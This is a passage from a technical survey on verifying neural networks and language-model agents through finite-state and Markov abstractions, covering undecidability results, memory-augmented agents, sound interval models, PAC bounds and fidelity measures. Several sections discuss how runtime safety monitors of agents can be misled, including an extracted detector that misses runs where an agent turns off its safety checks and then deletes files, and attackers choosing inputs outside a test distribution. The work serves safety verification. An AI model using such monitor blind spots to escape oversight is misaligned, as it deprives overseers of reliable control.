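To see whether the theory applies to ordinary networks, Merrill and colleagues trained LSTMs and QRNNs on strings of up to 64 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 2,048. They later repeated the experiments after finding that they had used a weaker kind of QRNN than the one in their proofs. One task was to recognise strings in which the numbers of a's and b's differ by less than five. In the corrected runs, every network was perfectly accurate at length 64, but on longer strings the basic QRNN's accuracy fell earlier than the others', as the theory predicts. Merrill and colleagues point out that a finite-state model can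 do well at the training length because the test strings are unlikely to contain configurations that were absent from training. An automaton extracted from a counting network could pass a test at that length for the same reason.

The logarithmic result for self-attention applies to one layer without information about token positions. Merrill and colleagues note that more layers or unbounded position information might raise the memory to $n$ bits. A later survey, *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021), lists the space complexity of transformers as an open question.

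### Proving that a network and an automaton agree

An analyst who has extracted an automaton from a network may want to prove that the two give every string the same probability. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, show that no algorithm can decide this equivalence for every pair of recurrent networks. Their result is for single-layer networks with rational weights, exact arithmetic and the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A string's probability is the product of the probabilities the network gives to each symbol and to the end of the string.

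In the proof, Chen and colleagues build a network that simulates a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite control and an unlimited tape. It runs one step of the machine for each letter "a" it reads. At each step, the network gives probability 1/2 to another "a" and 1/2 to the end of the string, unless the machine halts at that step, which raises the probability of ending to $e/(e+1)$, about 0.73. A second network always gives 1/2 to each. The two networks assign the same probability to every string exactly when the machine never halts, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary machine halts.

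The trivial network is equivalent to a probabilistic automaton with a single state, so the same argument applies to comparing a network with an automaton. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, state this as a theorem for probabilistic and weighted automata, again for ReLU networks with exact arithmetic. The comparison becomes decidable when restricted to a finite set of strings, but they show that it still takes exponential time in the worst case.

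Chen and colleagues also study consistent networks, whose probabilities for all finite strings add up to 1. For these networks, an algorithm can approximate the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any one string. It can list strings until the unlisted ones have a total probability below, say, 0.001 under each model, since no unlisted string's two probabilities can then differ by more than that. But Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary network is consistent. Approximating the largest difference over a finite set of strings is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP.

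The distance itself is a poor guide to how much two sources differ when strings are long. Suppose one source produces random 100-bit strings with an even number of 1s, and another produces random 100-bit strings with an odd number. They never produce the same string, but no string's probability differs between them by more than about $1.6 \times 10^{-30}$.

Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so the undecidability proofs don't strictly apply to them. A network with 1,000 units of 16 bits each has at most $2^{16000}$ hidden vectors, or about $10^{4816}$, so comparing it exhaustively with an automaton would eventually finish. The NP-hardness result is more relevant in practice, because Marzouk and de la Higuera show that it extends to limited precision and to LSTMs. It is still a worst-case result, so a network trained on a simple task may be much easier to compare.

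### What external memory adds

*Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) applies the same kind of analysis to agents. Its first theorem is that a language model with a finite context and deterministic output is equivalent to a finite-state machine. This is because there are finitely many possible contexts, and the current context and any new input determine the next one. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) had made the same observation about models that read strings of bounded length.

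A finite-state machine with unlimited read-write memory can be as powerful as any computer. Schuurmans showed this for an existing language model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B. Without changing the model's weights, he connected it to an external read-write memory and wrote a set of prompts with which it exactly simulates a universal Turing machine, which can run any program.

Viriyasuthee gives a general construction in which the agent's memory is a graph of notes. At each step the agent reads one note and a limited number of its neighbours. It can then add a note, or rewrite the current note and move to a neighbour, or stop. To simulate a Turing machine, the agent arranges the notes in a line, one for each cell of the tape. Each note holds the cell's symbol, a state of the machine and the direction in which the machine last moved. The agent uses the directions to identify the note it has just left and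 reads the machine's current state there, so it never needs to see more than a few notes at a time.

Restricted memory adds less computational power. Viriyasuthee proves that an agent is equivalent to a pushdown automaton, a finite-state machine with a stack, if it breaks tasks into subtasks, returns to the parent task when a subtask ends, and cannot rewrite earlier notes. The result also requires a limit on the number of subtasks and inputs under each task. He includes ReAct, a common design in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls, in this class. That seems right for the agent's own record of its work, but a ReAct agent with a shell can also write and later rewrite files, which gives it less restricted memory.

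Looking up old notes restores full computational power only if the set of labels for notes is unlimited and the lookup can depend on more than the current context. Standard retrieval systems build their queries from the current context, so they don't meet the second condition. An agent that can't look up earlier results is also slower because it has to recompute them. For example, computing the fifth Fibonacci number requires the third one twice, so the agent has to compute it twice. Viriyasuthee estimates that $N$ computations that depend on each other take on the order of $N^2$ steps with unrestricted memory and $2^N$ with only a stack.

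A language model can use its own text as external memory, without a separate device. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) proves that an unaided language model can simulate a universal Turing machine if its chain of thought has no length limit. The model uses the text as a queue, reading at one end and writing at the other. This result is compatible with the finite chain of Zekri and colleagues. In their scheme a token that leaves the window is lost, whereas here the text waiting in the queue lies outside the window and can grow without limit.

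### Does a bounded disk make this irrelevant?

No agent has unlimited memory. A one-terabyte disk holds $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits, so it has finitely many possible contents, and an agent that uses it is, strictly speaking, a finite-state machine. Whether the agent can ever reach a forbidden state is therefore decidable.

Having finitely many states is no help in practice, because even a 40-byte note has about $10^{96}$ possible contents, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The theorems about unlimited memory also point to a difficulty that remains when the disk is bounded. For example, a coding agent can write and run a short program that searches for a counterexample to an unsolved mathematical conjecture, and delete a directory if it finds one. To predict whether the agent will delete the directory, an analyst would have to settle the conjecture or run the search, which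 could take very long even though the bounded disk makes it finite.

These are worst cases, and most agents use their memory for simpler things. A to-do list with ten items, each either done or not done, has 1,024 states. If only the list affects whether the agent breaks a safety rule, a model checker can easily handle that many states. Limiting the number of actions per run also helps, because the agent can use only as much memory as it can read and write within that limit. But someone has to show that the rest of the disk doesn't matter, and that depends on the agent and the rule.

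Unlimited memory does not always make a system harder to check. Standard algorithms decide reachability for pushdown automata, whose stack has no limit, in time polynomial in the size of the automaton. For an agent, the automaton's states are the contexts, and their number is again the obstacle.

### When a short window is enough

A small model of the last few tokens or log entries can work well if older events have little effect on what happens next. Akman, Feldman Starosta and colleagues (2026), in *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?*, study how large the error is when the source may depend on its entire past. They compare the best prediction from the full history with the best prediction from the last $M$ observations, and measure the largest difference in the probability of any event, averaged over histories.

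For a source whose statistics stay the same over time, an entropy gap bounds the error. This gap is the extra uncertainty about the next observation when only the last $M$ observations are known. It shrinks to zero as $M$ grows, but extremely slowly for some sources.

They obtain a definite rate for hidden Markov models. If the hidden process depends on its last $N$ states, the error decays like

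$$\alpha^{\lfloor M/N \rfloor},$$

where $\alpha$ is below 1 if the model forgets its starting point fast enough. An observer who discards everything before the last $M$ observations is in the same position as one who started watching at that moment with a wrong belief about the hidden state. If later observations and random changes in the hidden state correct the wrong belief quickly, the window can be short.

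For example, suppose an agent switches between a careful mode and a careless mode with probability 5% at each step. If its log contains almost no information about the mode, an error in the initial belief shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step and takes 44 steps to fall below 1% of its original size. With four possible log labels, there are about $3 \times 10^{26}$ windows of that length, so the model is too large to check even though the error shrinks exponentially. If the agent switches with probability 25%, the factor is 0.5 and seven steps are enough, which gives 16,384 windows and a model small enough to check.

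Akman and colleagues assume that every hidden state produces every observation with at least some minimum probability. Agent logs often violate this assumption, since an agent with read-only access can never produce the entry "file written". The access example from the previous section fails for a different reason, which is that the *command* steps never correct a wrong belief about the type of access. Tests on recorded runs can show how much real agents depend on their history.

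### Could long contexts make the model first-order?

In *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout*, Xu and Fang (2026) reach the much stronger conclusion that generation from a transformer approaches a first-order Markov chain as the context grows. The state would be just the current token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the chain would have 50,000 states and a transition table of 2.5 billion entries, which fits on an ordinary server.

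An attention head outputs a weighted average over the tokens so far, and each token matters less as more enter the average. Under Xu and Fang's assumptions, the output approaches a fixed matrix times the vector of the current token, up to a scaling factor. The matrix depends on the head's weights and on the covariance of the inputs, which describes how their components vary together. Across many layers, the final hidden state approaches a function of the current token alone, at a rate of $1/t$ after $t$ tokens. Xu and Fang use this to explain why language models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves.

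The assumptions are very strong. The input vectors must come from a source whose statistics never change, and distant inputs must be nearly independent. Their distribution must also be elliptical, meaning a stretched version of one that looks the same in every direction. A vocabulary does not meet this condition, because it is a finite set of vectors and no finite set looks the same in every direction. The theorem on the speed of convergence also limits the variance of the attention scores to 1. In a long context, this excludes heads that put most of their weight on a single token, as a head must do to copy a file name from far back in the prompt.

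An agent's prompt starts with instructions and continues with a mixture of code, error messages and tool results, so its statistics are far from constant. Because the limiting matrix depends on the covariance of the inputs, contexts with different statistics lead to different chains. The result may well describe a model that is already stuck in a loop, but it gives no reason to model a working agent as a first-order chain.

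### Histories that no window can summarise

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) includes a case in which every window fails. Yan and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial sequences, each governed by a hidden variable that the model must infer. In one experiment, the hidden variable is the transition table of a six-state Markov chain. After a long enough context, a well-trained model's hidden vector should settle to a function of the transition table and the current token. The same framework covers chains that depend on the last few tokens if the window replaces the current token, and Yan and colleagues tested this with windows of up to ten tokens.

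In another experiment, the hidden variable is one of the 16,796 Dyck strings of 20 brackets, which are sequences in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one. Each position in the sequence the model reads has a 25% chance of showing the string's next bracket and otherwise shows a random background symbol. Predicting the next bracket requires tracking how far the string has progressed, which depends on every bracket since the beginning. The hidden vector does not settle to a function of the hidden variable and the current token, so it keeps more information about the preceding text.

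If all the strings are equally likely, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on how many brackets have appeared and how many are still open. These counts have 66 possible combinations, so a machine with 66 states gives the probabilities exactly. Yan and colleagues say this structure allows no compact summary, but that is true only of windows. With six background symbols and two brackets, there are over $10^{18}$ windows of 20 symbols, and none of them is always enough to determine the probabilities. An analyst who only lengthened the window would never find the 66-state model.

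In a similar example from reinforcement learning, the agent must remember one old observation instead of a count. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues, 2025) uses a maze in which an agent sees a coloured signal, walks down a long grey corridor and must turn left or right depending on the colour. An agent that remembers only its most recent observations needs the last 16 in the training maze, and more in longer mazes. The paper's method lets the agent choose which observation to discard, so two stored observations are enough for a maze of any length. After training on the short maze, the agent also solved one with a million steps.

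Two observations are enough to act well but not to predict what happens next. An agent that remembers the colour and sees a grey wall doesn't know how far it is from the junction, as Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge. A Markov chain built on this memory would predict the correct turn but give the wrong probability of reaching the junction within ten steps. A memory that is good enough for the agent may therefore be too small for model checking a safety rule with a time limit.

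## Estimated models and proven bounds

How strongly a check on a finite model supports a conclusion about the original system depends on how the analyst built the model. The analyst can prove that the model includes everything the original can do, which makes the model's worst case an upper bound on the original's risk. Alternatively, the analyst can estimate the model from recorded runs, which gives a best guess with some statistical error.

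Suppose a coding agent stays in *work* with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise ends the run in *done* or *unsafe*. Suppose we have also proved that the probability of moving from *work* to *unsafe* is always between 0.01 and 0.03, whatever happened earlier in the run. Since the run ends with probability 0.1 at each step, the probability that it eventually ends in *unsafe* is between 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 and 0.03/0.1 = 0.3. These bounds hold even if the probability of moving to *unsafe* changes within its range from step to step.

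An analyst with logs but no proof might count 20 unsafe moves in 1,000 departures from *work*. That gives an estimated probability of 0.02 per step and an eventual risk of 0.2, but the real risk could be higher or lower. If a safety rule allows a risk of at most 0.25, the estimated model meets the limit, though the real system might not. The interval model cannot determine whether the system meets that limit, but it proves that the system meets a limit of 0.3.

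### Including every behaviour

A sound model can merge states that behave differently, because it keeps each state's distribution over next states as an option. Suppose *error* covers both first errors, which lead to *unsafe* with probability 0.05, and repeated errors, which do so with probability 0.2. The merged state then has two possible distributions, which makes the model an MDP, and the model checker uses the worse one at every visit.

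The relation between the two models is called simulation. Each concrete state $s$ belongs to an abstract state $a$. Whenever $s$ can move according to a distribution $\mu$, $a$ must be able to move according to a distribution $\hat\mu$ that gives each abstract state the total probability that $\mu$ gives to its members. An abstract state counts as unsafe if any of its members is unsafe.

Write $p_k(s)$ for the real probability of reaching an unsafe state within $k$ steps, and $q_k(a)$ for the maximum probability in the finite model. At $k=0$, $p_0(s) \le q_0(a)$ because of how the unsafe label works. If the inequality holds for $k$ steps, then for any $s$ that is not already unsafe,

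$$p_{k+1}(s) = \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,p_k(s') \;\le\; \sum_{a'} \hat\mu(a')\,q_k(a') \;\le\; q_{k+1}(a).$$

The last step holds because $\hat\mu$ is one of the options at $a$ and $q_{k+1}$ is the maximum over all of them. The argument does not require the partition to be lumpable.

Wachter and colleagues illustrate this with a loop that counts up to $N$, which can be any integer above 2. At each step the counter goes up with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1 it stays the same, and if it was one short of $N$, the program enters a bad state. Three conditions are enough to describe the infinitely many concrete states: whether the counter is more than one short of $N$, whether it is exactly one short, and whether the program is in the bad state. The abstract state for "more than one short" has two options, because only its highest counter value can move to "exactly one short". The maximum probability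 of reaching the bad state in the abstract model is 0.1, which is also the true value for every $N$.

They also checked a protocol that sends a file in pieces and resends each lost piece a limited number of times. For a 16-piece file, they used a single finite model to show that the probability that the sender does not report success is at most 0.000423 for every limit of two or more retransmissions. The bound is exact when the limit is two.

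Other sound models give bounds too loose to be useful. For example, a program might always try a command three times and then fail. If the three attempts share one abstract state, that state has two options, trying again with certainty or failing with certainty. The model's upper bound on the probability of failure at the first step is therefore 1, although the true probability is 0. A failed check on a sound model does not show that the system is unsafe, because the worst case may combine options that no real run can combine.

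### Bounding a neural controller

To build such a model for a neural network, a program has to work out what the network does on infinitely many inputs at once. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) presents MOSAIC, a tool that does this for networks trained by trial and error to control a simple machine. The network reads a few numbers, such as the angle and speed of a pole, and picks an action. Known equations give the next state, and the probabilities come from random faults. In the experiments, a fault made each action run twice with probability 0.2.

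An abstract state in MOSAIC is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each number in the state. The tool computes bounds on the network's output over the box. If these bounds guarantee a single action throughout the box, the tool keeps it; otherwise it cuts the box in half and checks each half. For each box it keeps, the tool uses interval arithmetic to compute a new box that must contain every possible next state. Repeating this for $k$ steps produces an MDP, and PRISM computes its maximum probability of failure.

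MOSAIC computed failure bounds for up to seven steps on two standard control problems. For balancing a pole on a pivot, the analysis used about 225,000 abstract states after refinement and took roughly 50 minutes. For balancing a pole on a moving cart, it used up to 75,000 states and took about 30 minutes. The failure bound was close to zero for large parts of the starting region, but seven steps is a very short part of normal operation, since the training episodes for these controllers lasted up to 1,000 steps.

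Some controllers choose actions at random, with probabilities that vary from state to state, so a box has a range of probabilities for each action. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, handle this with an interval MDP, whose transitions have lower and upper probabilities instead of a single number. An optimisation program bounds the network's output scores over each region, and the tool splits the region until the range for every action is narrower than a chosen width. The solver then searches for the worst combination of options and probabilities.

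The results depend heavily on the shape of the regions. In one benchmark, a controller has to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. The table gives the results for the larger of two starting regions. "Merging" means the tool reuses an old region when a new one lies entirely inside it, which saves time but loses precision.

| Shape of region | Merging | Abstract states | Bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
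| Rectangle | yes | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 |
| Octagon | yes | 6,273 | 0 | 33 |
| Rectangle | no | 23,337 | 0.006 | 91 |
| Octagon | no | 16,837 | 0 | 111 |

All four bounds are correct, and the octagons prove that this controller never fails within 20 steps. Using only rectangles with merging would have given a bound of 63% for the same controller. For an adaptive cruise control over seven steps, the bounds on a single controller ranged from 0.031 to 0.62, depending on the settings. Bacci and Parker reached six steps for a pendulum. These horizons were typically the longest they could check within three hours.

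These proofs also depend on the equations for the environment. If the real pole has more friction than the model assumes, its behaviour may fall outside the boxes, and the bound no longer applies.

### Splitting states only where it matters

Policy predicate abstraction removes the limit on the number of steps. It works like ordinary predicate abstraction but includes only the transitions that the neural policy can cause. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to systems with random transitions. The state variables are bounded integers, as in a sliding-tile puzzle.

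The algorithm starts with a single condition, which separates unsafe states from all others, and computes the maximum probability of reaching an unsafe state in the resulting model. If this probability does not exceed the permitted level, the policy is safe. Otherwise, the algorithm collects abstract paths to unsafe states until their total probability exceeds the permitted level, and tests whether they correspond to real behaviour. A path may be impossible under the rules of the environment, or the policy may never choose the actions it needs. Even if each path is possible by itself, there may be no single starting state that allows enough of them. In each case, the algorithm adds conditions that separate the wrongly merged states and repeats the calculation.

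Because there are finitely many concrete states, this must end eventually, but Vinzent and colleagues limited each of 32 test cases to 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. The algorithm finished 16. In ten of those, it found that the policy's risk of failure was at least 0.95 in the worst case. In the other six, it narrowed the risk to a small range, such as 0.17 to 0.19. Ten of the unfinished cases ended with a range of 0.1 to 1, which is almost uninformative. The lowest upper bound in any of the 32 cases was 0.19, so these experiments show that the method can measure a large risk precisely, but not yet that it can certify a small one. General-purpose model checkers finished only one case.

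The networks in these three sets of experiments have at most 192 hidden units, and a few equations or rules describe each environment completely. Language models are far larger, and nobody has written down such rules for the machine where an agent runs shell commands. If the environment is known and discrete, a policy with finite memory, called a finite-state controller, is much easier to check.

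### Invariants for recurrent networks

A recurrent network is harder to verify because its hidden vector depends on the whole input sequence. Writing out one copy of the network for each step makes the problem grow with the length of the sequence. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, instead look for an invariant, which is a condition that is true at the start and that each step preserves.

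For example, take a network with a single hidden number, $h_t = 0.6h_{t-1} + 0.4x_t$, that starts at zero and receives inputs between 0 and 0.5. If $h_{t-1}$ is at most 0.5, then $h_t$ is at most $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. The hidden number therefore never exceeds 0.5, however long the input is, and a network that raises an alarm only when $h$ is above 0.8 will never raise one. The proof checks only a single step, which involves no recurrence. Jacoby and colleagues report that their prototype, which automatically finds invariants like this bound, performed orders of magnitude better than earlier methods.

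An invariant holds for every permitted input sequence of any length, but it gives no probabilities. It also has to be strong enough to rule out the bad outcome, and a simple range for each hidden unit may not be. Related work certifies that small disturbances do not change a network's answer, for instance that it still recognises the word "stop" in a noisy recording. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) presents a tool for this and describes the methods available at the time as limited to simple models and datasets.

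### Testing the network as a black box

It is also possible to get a guarantee without looking inside the network at all. Suppose a recurrent network accepts or rejects strings, and the safety property lists strings that it must reject. An analyst chooses a probability distribution over strings, draws $m$ of them and runs the network on each. If the network violated the property on a share $\varepsilon$ or more of strings from that distribution, the probability of seeing no violation would be at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. This is below $\delta$ once

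$$m \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, 300 strings are enough. If all 300 pass, the analyst can be 95% confident that the network violates the property on fewer than 1% of strings. This is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee.

Random strings may miss a violation that a directed search would find. Mayr and Yovine's work and *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) therefore combine sampling with algorithms such as L*, which build an automaton from a network's answers to queries. A model checker looks for a string that produces a violation in the automaton, and the analyst then runs the network on that string to check whether the violation is real. If the automaton has no violations and agrees with the network on 300 fresh random strings, the same 1% guarantee applies. But a wrong automaton could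 pass by chance each time the algorithm revises and retests it, so later rounds need larger samples.

The error here is measured as a share of strings drawn from the chosen distribution. If the analyst generates strings by stopping with probability 0.1 before each symbol, strings of 100 or more symbols have a total probability of about 0.003%. A network could violate the property on all of them and would still almost certainly pass the test. This matters a great deal if an attacker chooses the inputs, since they have no reason to follow the analyst's distribution.

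### Guarantees for an estimated chain

Estimated Markov chains can also have PAC guarantees. The simplest guarantee covers the probability that a run fails before it finishes, when every run begins in the same state. A chain built from plain frequency estimates has a failure probability exactly equal to the observed share of failing runs, so the usual bounds for estimating a single proportion apply to it. The Chernoff bound requires about 18,400 independent runs to estimate the failure rate to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. A sharper bound that uses the observed rate requires about 7,800 if that rate is 0.113, as in the coding agent's table.

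This guarantee covers one property from one starting state, but a monitor also needs the risk for runs that are already under way.

A stronger theorem covers every starting state and a family of properties based on computation tree logic (CTL), a relative of PCTL that describes which futures are possible instead of how probable they are. These properties include the probability of eventually reaching *unsafe*, of avoiding it forever, and of staying in states from which *done* is reachable until some other condition becomes true. The analyst must know which moves are possible, but not how likely they are. Otherwise, if the only move leading to *unsafe* were missing from the logs, the chain would give a risk of zero.

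The theorem uses smoothing, which adds a small number $\alpha$ to the count of every possible move so that none gets a probability of zero. If state $i$ has $n_i$ recorded departures and $k_i$ possible successors, and $n_{ij}$ departures go to $j$, the estimate and the prescribed value of $\alpha$ are

$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}+\alpha_i}{n_i + k_i\alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{n_i^2\,\varepsilon}{10\,k_i^2\,\max_j n_{ij}}.$$

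This keeps the distortion caused by smoothing below a tenth of the permitted statistical error. The resulting $\alpha$ is often far smaller than the one imaginary observation that analysts commonly add. The agent in the earlier example left *error* ten times and never went to *unsafe*, one of four possible destinations. Adding one imaginary observation per move gave a 7% probability of going there. If six of the ten departures went to *work* and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the formula gives $\alpha$ of about 0.005 and a probability of 0.05%. Neither estimate is reliable, because ten departures without an unsafe move are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true probability as high as 26%. The theorem's guarantee requires far more departures.

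Any such theorem has limits, because linear temporal logic (LTL) can describe patterns of any length along a single run, and no finite amount of data makes an estimated chain accurate for all of them. Suppose a system tosses a fair coin at every step and the estimated chain gives heads a probability of 0.501. Over ten million tosses, the probability that more than 50.05% are heads is below 0.1% for the system and above 99.9% for the chain. If the chain's error were smaller, a longer pattern would produce the same gap.

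A tiny error can also change the truth value of a PCTL formula. For example, `P<=0.5 [ F "unsafe" ]` is true if the risk is exactly 0.5 and false if it is 0.5001. For a simple bound like this one, the analyst can leave a margin by accepting only if the estimated risk plus $\varepsilon$ is below the limit.

### When a tiny error becomes a large one

Suppose an agent stays in *work* with probability 0.999 and moves to *done* or *unsafe* with probability 0.0005 each. Its eventual risk is 0.5. If the probabilities of moving to *done* and *unsafe* change to 0.0001 and 0.0009, the risk rises to 0.9, even though no entry in the table has changed by more than 0.0004.

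The error grows because the run spends about 1,000 steps in *work* before it ends, and the difference applies at every one of them. A number called the conditioning of the chain measures this effect. For a given target, call a state undecided if a run from there may or may not reach the target. Let $\ell$ be the smallest number of steps within which every undecided state has some chance of leading to a decided one, and let $c$ be the lowest of these chances. If the two chains have the same possible moves, and the differences in each row of the table add up to at most $\eta$, then their probabilities of reaching the target differ by at most

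$$\frac{\ell}{c}\,\eta .$$

$B$ is the largest value of $\ell/c$ over all targets. In the example, *work* is the only undecided state, $\ell$ is 1 and $c$ is 0.001, so $B$ is 1,000. The two changed entries give $\eta = 0.0008$ and a bound of 0.8, twice the actual difference of 0.4. Under its original table, the coding agent leaves the undecided states much sooner. Its lowest chance of leaving them in one step is 0.1, from *error*, so $B$ is 10.

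The number of departures that the theorem requires from every state grows with the square of $B$. An analyst can compute $B$ from the estimated chain, and it is worth doing so before trusting any long-run probability. In the example, only about 100 of the 100,000 recorded departures from *work* leave the state, and only those 100 contain information about where the run ends. With 5,000 departures, the expected number of unsafe moves is 2.5 if the risk is 0.5 and 4.5 if it is 0.9, so an analyst could hardly distinguish the two risks from the data.

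The theorem also requires enough departures from every state, which is hard to achieve for rare states. If only one run in a thousand reaches a state, collecting 1,000 departures from it takes about a million runs. The guarantee for the overall failure rate does not have this requirement.

Some systems produce one long record instead of many separate runs. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains*, show that the length needed to learn a chain's transition table from one record depends on the share of time the chain spends in its rarest state and on its spectral gap, which measures how quickly the effect of its starting state fades. Both can be estimated from the record. *Minimax estimation of the pseudo-spectral gap of continuous Markov chains* (2026) extends estimation of a related gap to chains with continuous states.

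### What the guarantee assumes

All these bounds for estimated tables assume that the recorded process is a Markov chain on the states the analyst chose. The value of $\delta$ accounts for unlucky samples but not for a bad choice of states.

In the earlier example where the type of access decided how each run ended, the estimated chain assigns a risk of 0.5 to a run with write access, but the true risk is 1. Every run in this chain reaches its outcome in two steps, so $B$ is only 2, and a large enough sample would satisfy every numerical requirement of the theorem. An analyst who applied the theorem could report 95% confidence that the risk is within 0.01 of 0.5. More data would reduce the reported error, but the actual error would remain 0.5.

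Adding confidence intervals to an estimated chain doesn't make it a sound interval model either. As the data grow, the interval for the merged *error* state narrows around an average of 0.05 and 0.2, and eventually excludes both. A sound interval has to cover the lowest and highest values among the concrete states in the group. Logs of a language-model agent can't supply those values, because the agent rarely sees exactly the same prompt and files twice.

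The guarantee for the overall failure rate requires only independent runs under the same conditions, because it bounds a simple proportion. But the guarantees for other starting states, which are the ones a runtime monitor needs, depend fully on the Markov assumption. This matters for ProbGuard, which uses PAC bounds of this kind for the chains it learns from agent runs.

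## How the closeness of a finite model to the original is measured

PAC guarantees do not cover errors caused by a bad choice of states, so researchers also compare the finite model's predictions with the original system's behaviour. They measure this closeness, called fidelity, in many ways, and a model can score almost perfectly on one measure and fail completely on another.

### Agreement on test strings

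If a network $N$ accepts or rejects strings and $A$ is an automaton extracted from it, the simplest measure is the share of test strings on which the two agree:

$$\text{agreement} = \Pr_{w \sim D}[A(w) = N(w)].$$

Here $D$ is the distribution from which the analyst draws the test strings, and the result can depend heavily on it.

Suppose a recurrent network reads the log of a coding agent and flags suspicious runs. Each log entry is one of ten possible types. The network flags any log that ends in *fail*, and any log whose last two entries are *checks off* and *delete*. An automaton extracted from the network has two states and remembers only whether the last entry was *fail*.

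If the test logs consist of random entries, all equally likely, one log in 100 ends in *checks off, delete*. The automaton is right about all the others, so it agrees with the network on 99% of logs. But it misses every run in which the agent turned off its safety checks and then deleted something, and the network was presumably meant to detect those runs. If an attacker could make every run end this way, agreement would be zero.

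Even the 99% is less impressive than it looks, because an automaton that never flags anything would score 89%. Reporting agreement separately for each class of string that matters is more useful. Here, agreement is 100% for logs ending in *fail* and 0% for logs ending in *checks off, delete*. Reading the disagreements, as well as counting them, is also useful. A test of 300 random logs would contain about three, all of the same kind.

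### Distances between next-symbol distributions

Networks that output probabilities allow a finer comparison. Let $p$ be the original's distribution over the next symbol after some history, and $q$ the finite model's. Their total variation distance is

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|,$$

which equals the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of symbols. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, use a looser criterion to extract probabilistic automata from recurrent networks. Two distributions match if no single symbol's probability differs by more than a tolerance $t$. They call the largest single-symbol gap total variation, but the two quantities can be far apart. If $p$ gives 0.02 to each of 50 symbols and nothing to 50 others, while $q$ gives 0.01 to all 100, the largest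 gap is 0.01 and the total variation is 0.5.

Weiss and colleagues check a finished automaton by sampling strings and comparing its next-symbol distribution with the original network's after every prefix. This check can miss a large difference after a rare prefix, because the sample may not include that prefix.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities of whole strings:

$$D(p_s \,\|\, p_a) = \sum_w p_s(w)\log\frac{p_s(w)}{p_a(w)}.$$

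Suresh, Roark and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating probabilistic models as weighted finite automata*, choose an automaton's weights to minimise this divergence from a source $p_s$. The divergence is infinite if the automaton gives probability zero to any string that the source can produce, which a single missing transition can cause. Smoothing the automaton makes the divergence finite. Suresh and colleagues prove that the divergence is a sum of next-symbol errors, each weighted by how often the source is expected to reach the history where it occurs, so errors after rare histories add very little.

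Suppose one run in 1,000 reaches a history after which the network gives *delete* a probability of 0.9 and the automaton gives it 0.01, with *read* as the only alternative. This error adds only 0.0055 bits to the divergence. Suppose also that every run includes ten fair coin tosses, and the automaton gives heads a probability of 0.55 each time. These errors add 0.07 bits, about 13 times as much, so an analyst minimising the divergence would correct the coin probabilities before the probability of *delete*.

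Perplexity is a related score on a test text of $N$ symbols:

$$\mathrm{PP} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{q(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})}\Big)^{1/N}.$$

Lower perplexity is better, but the lowest possible value depends on how unpredictable the source is. A model that gives heads and tails equal probability has a perplexity of 2 on fair coin tosses, the lowest any model can achieve. It also has a perplexity of 2 on a sequence that alternates between heads and tails, where a two-state automaton would score 1. Perplexity therefore needs a baseline, preferably the original network's score on the same text.

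Other scores use only the order of the predictions. In work on extracted automata, the word error rate is the share of positions at which the finite model's most likely next symbol differs from the original's. (In speech recognition, the same name refers to a count of wrong, missing and extra words.) Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) compares the top $k$ predictions:

$$\mathrm{NDCG}_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} p(a_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} p(b_i)/\log_2(i+1)},$$

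where $a_i$ is the finite model's $i$-th choice and $b_i$ the original's. These scores suit a phone keyboard that suggests the next word, but they are unsafe for estimating risk. If the network always gives *read* 0.55 and *delete* 0.45, and the automaton gives them 0.999 and 0.001, the word error rate is a perfect 0 and the NDCG a perfect 1.

### Scores for the chain itself

Song and colleagues collect twelve scores for choosing among Markov models of a language model. Most describe the finite model and its states, without comparing its predicted moves with the language model's. Several of the scores use a label attached to each hidden vector, such as the probability that the answer is true. An abstract state's label is the average of the labels of the hidden vectors in it.

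| Score | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Succinctness | Number of abstract states divided by number of concrete states |
| Coverage | Abstract states that appear only in test data, as a share of all abstract states |
| Sensitivity | Share of test vectors that change abstract state after a small disturbance |
| Sink states | How often a state returns to itself with probability 1 |
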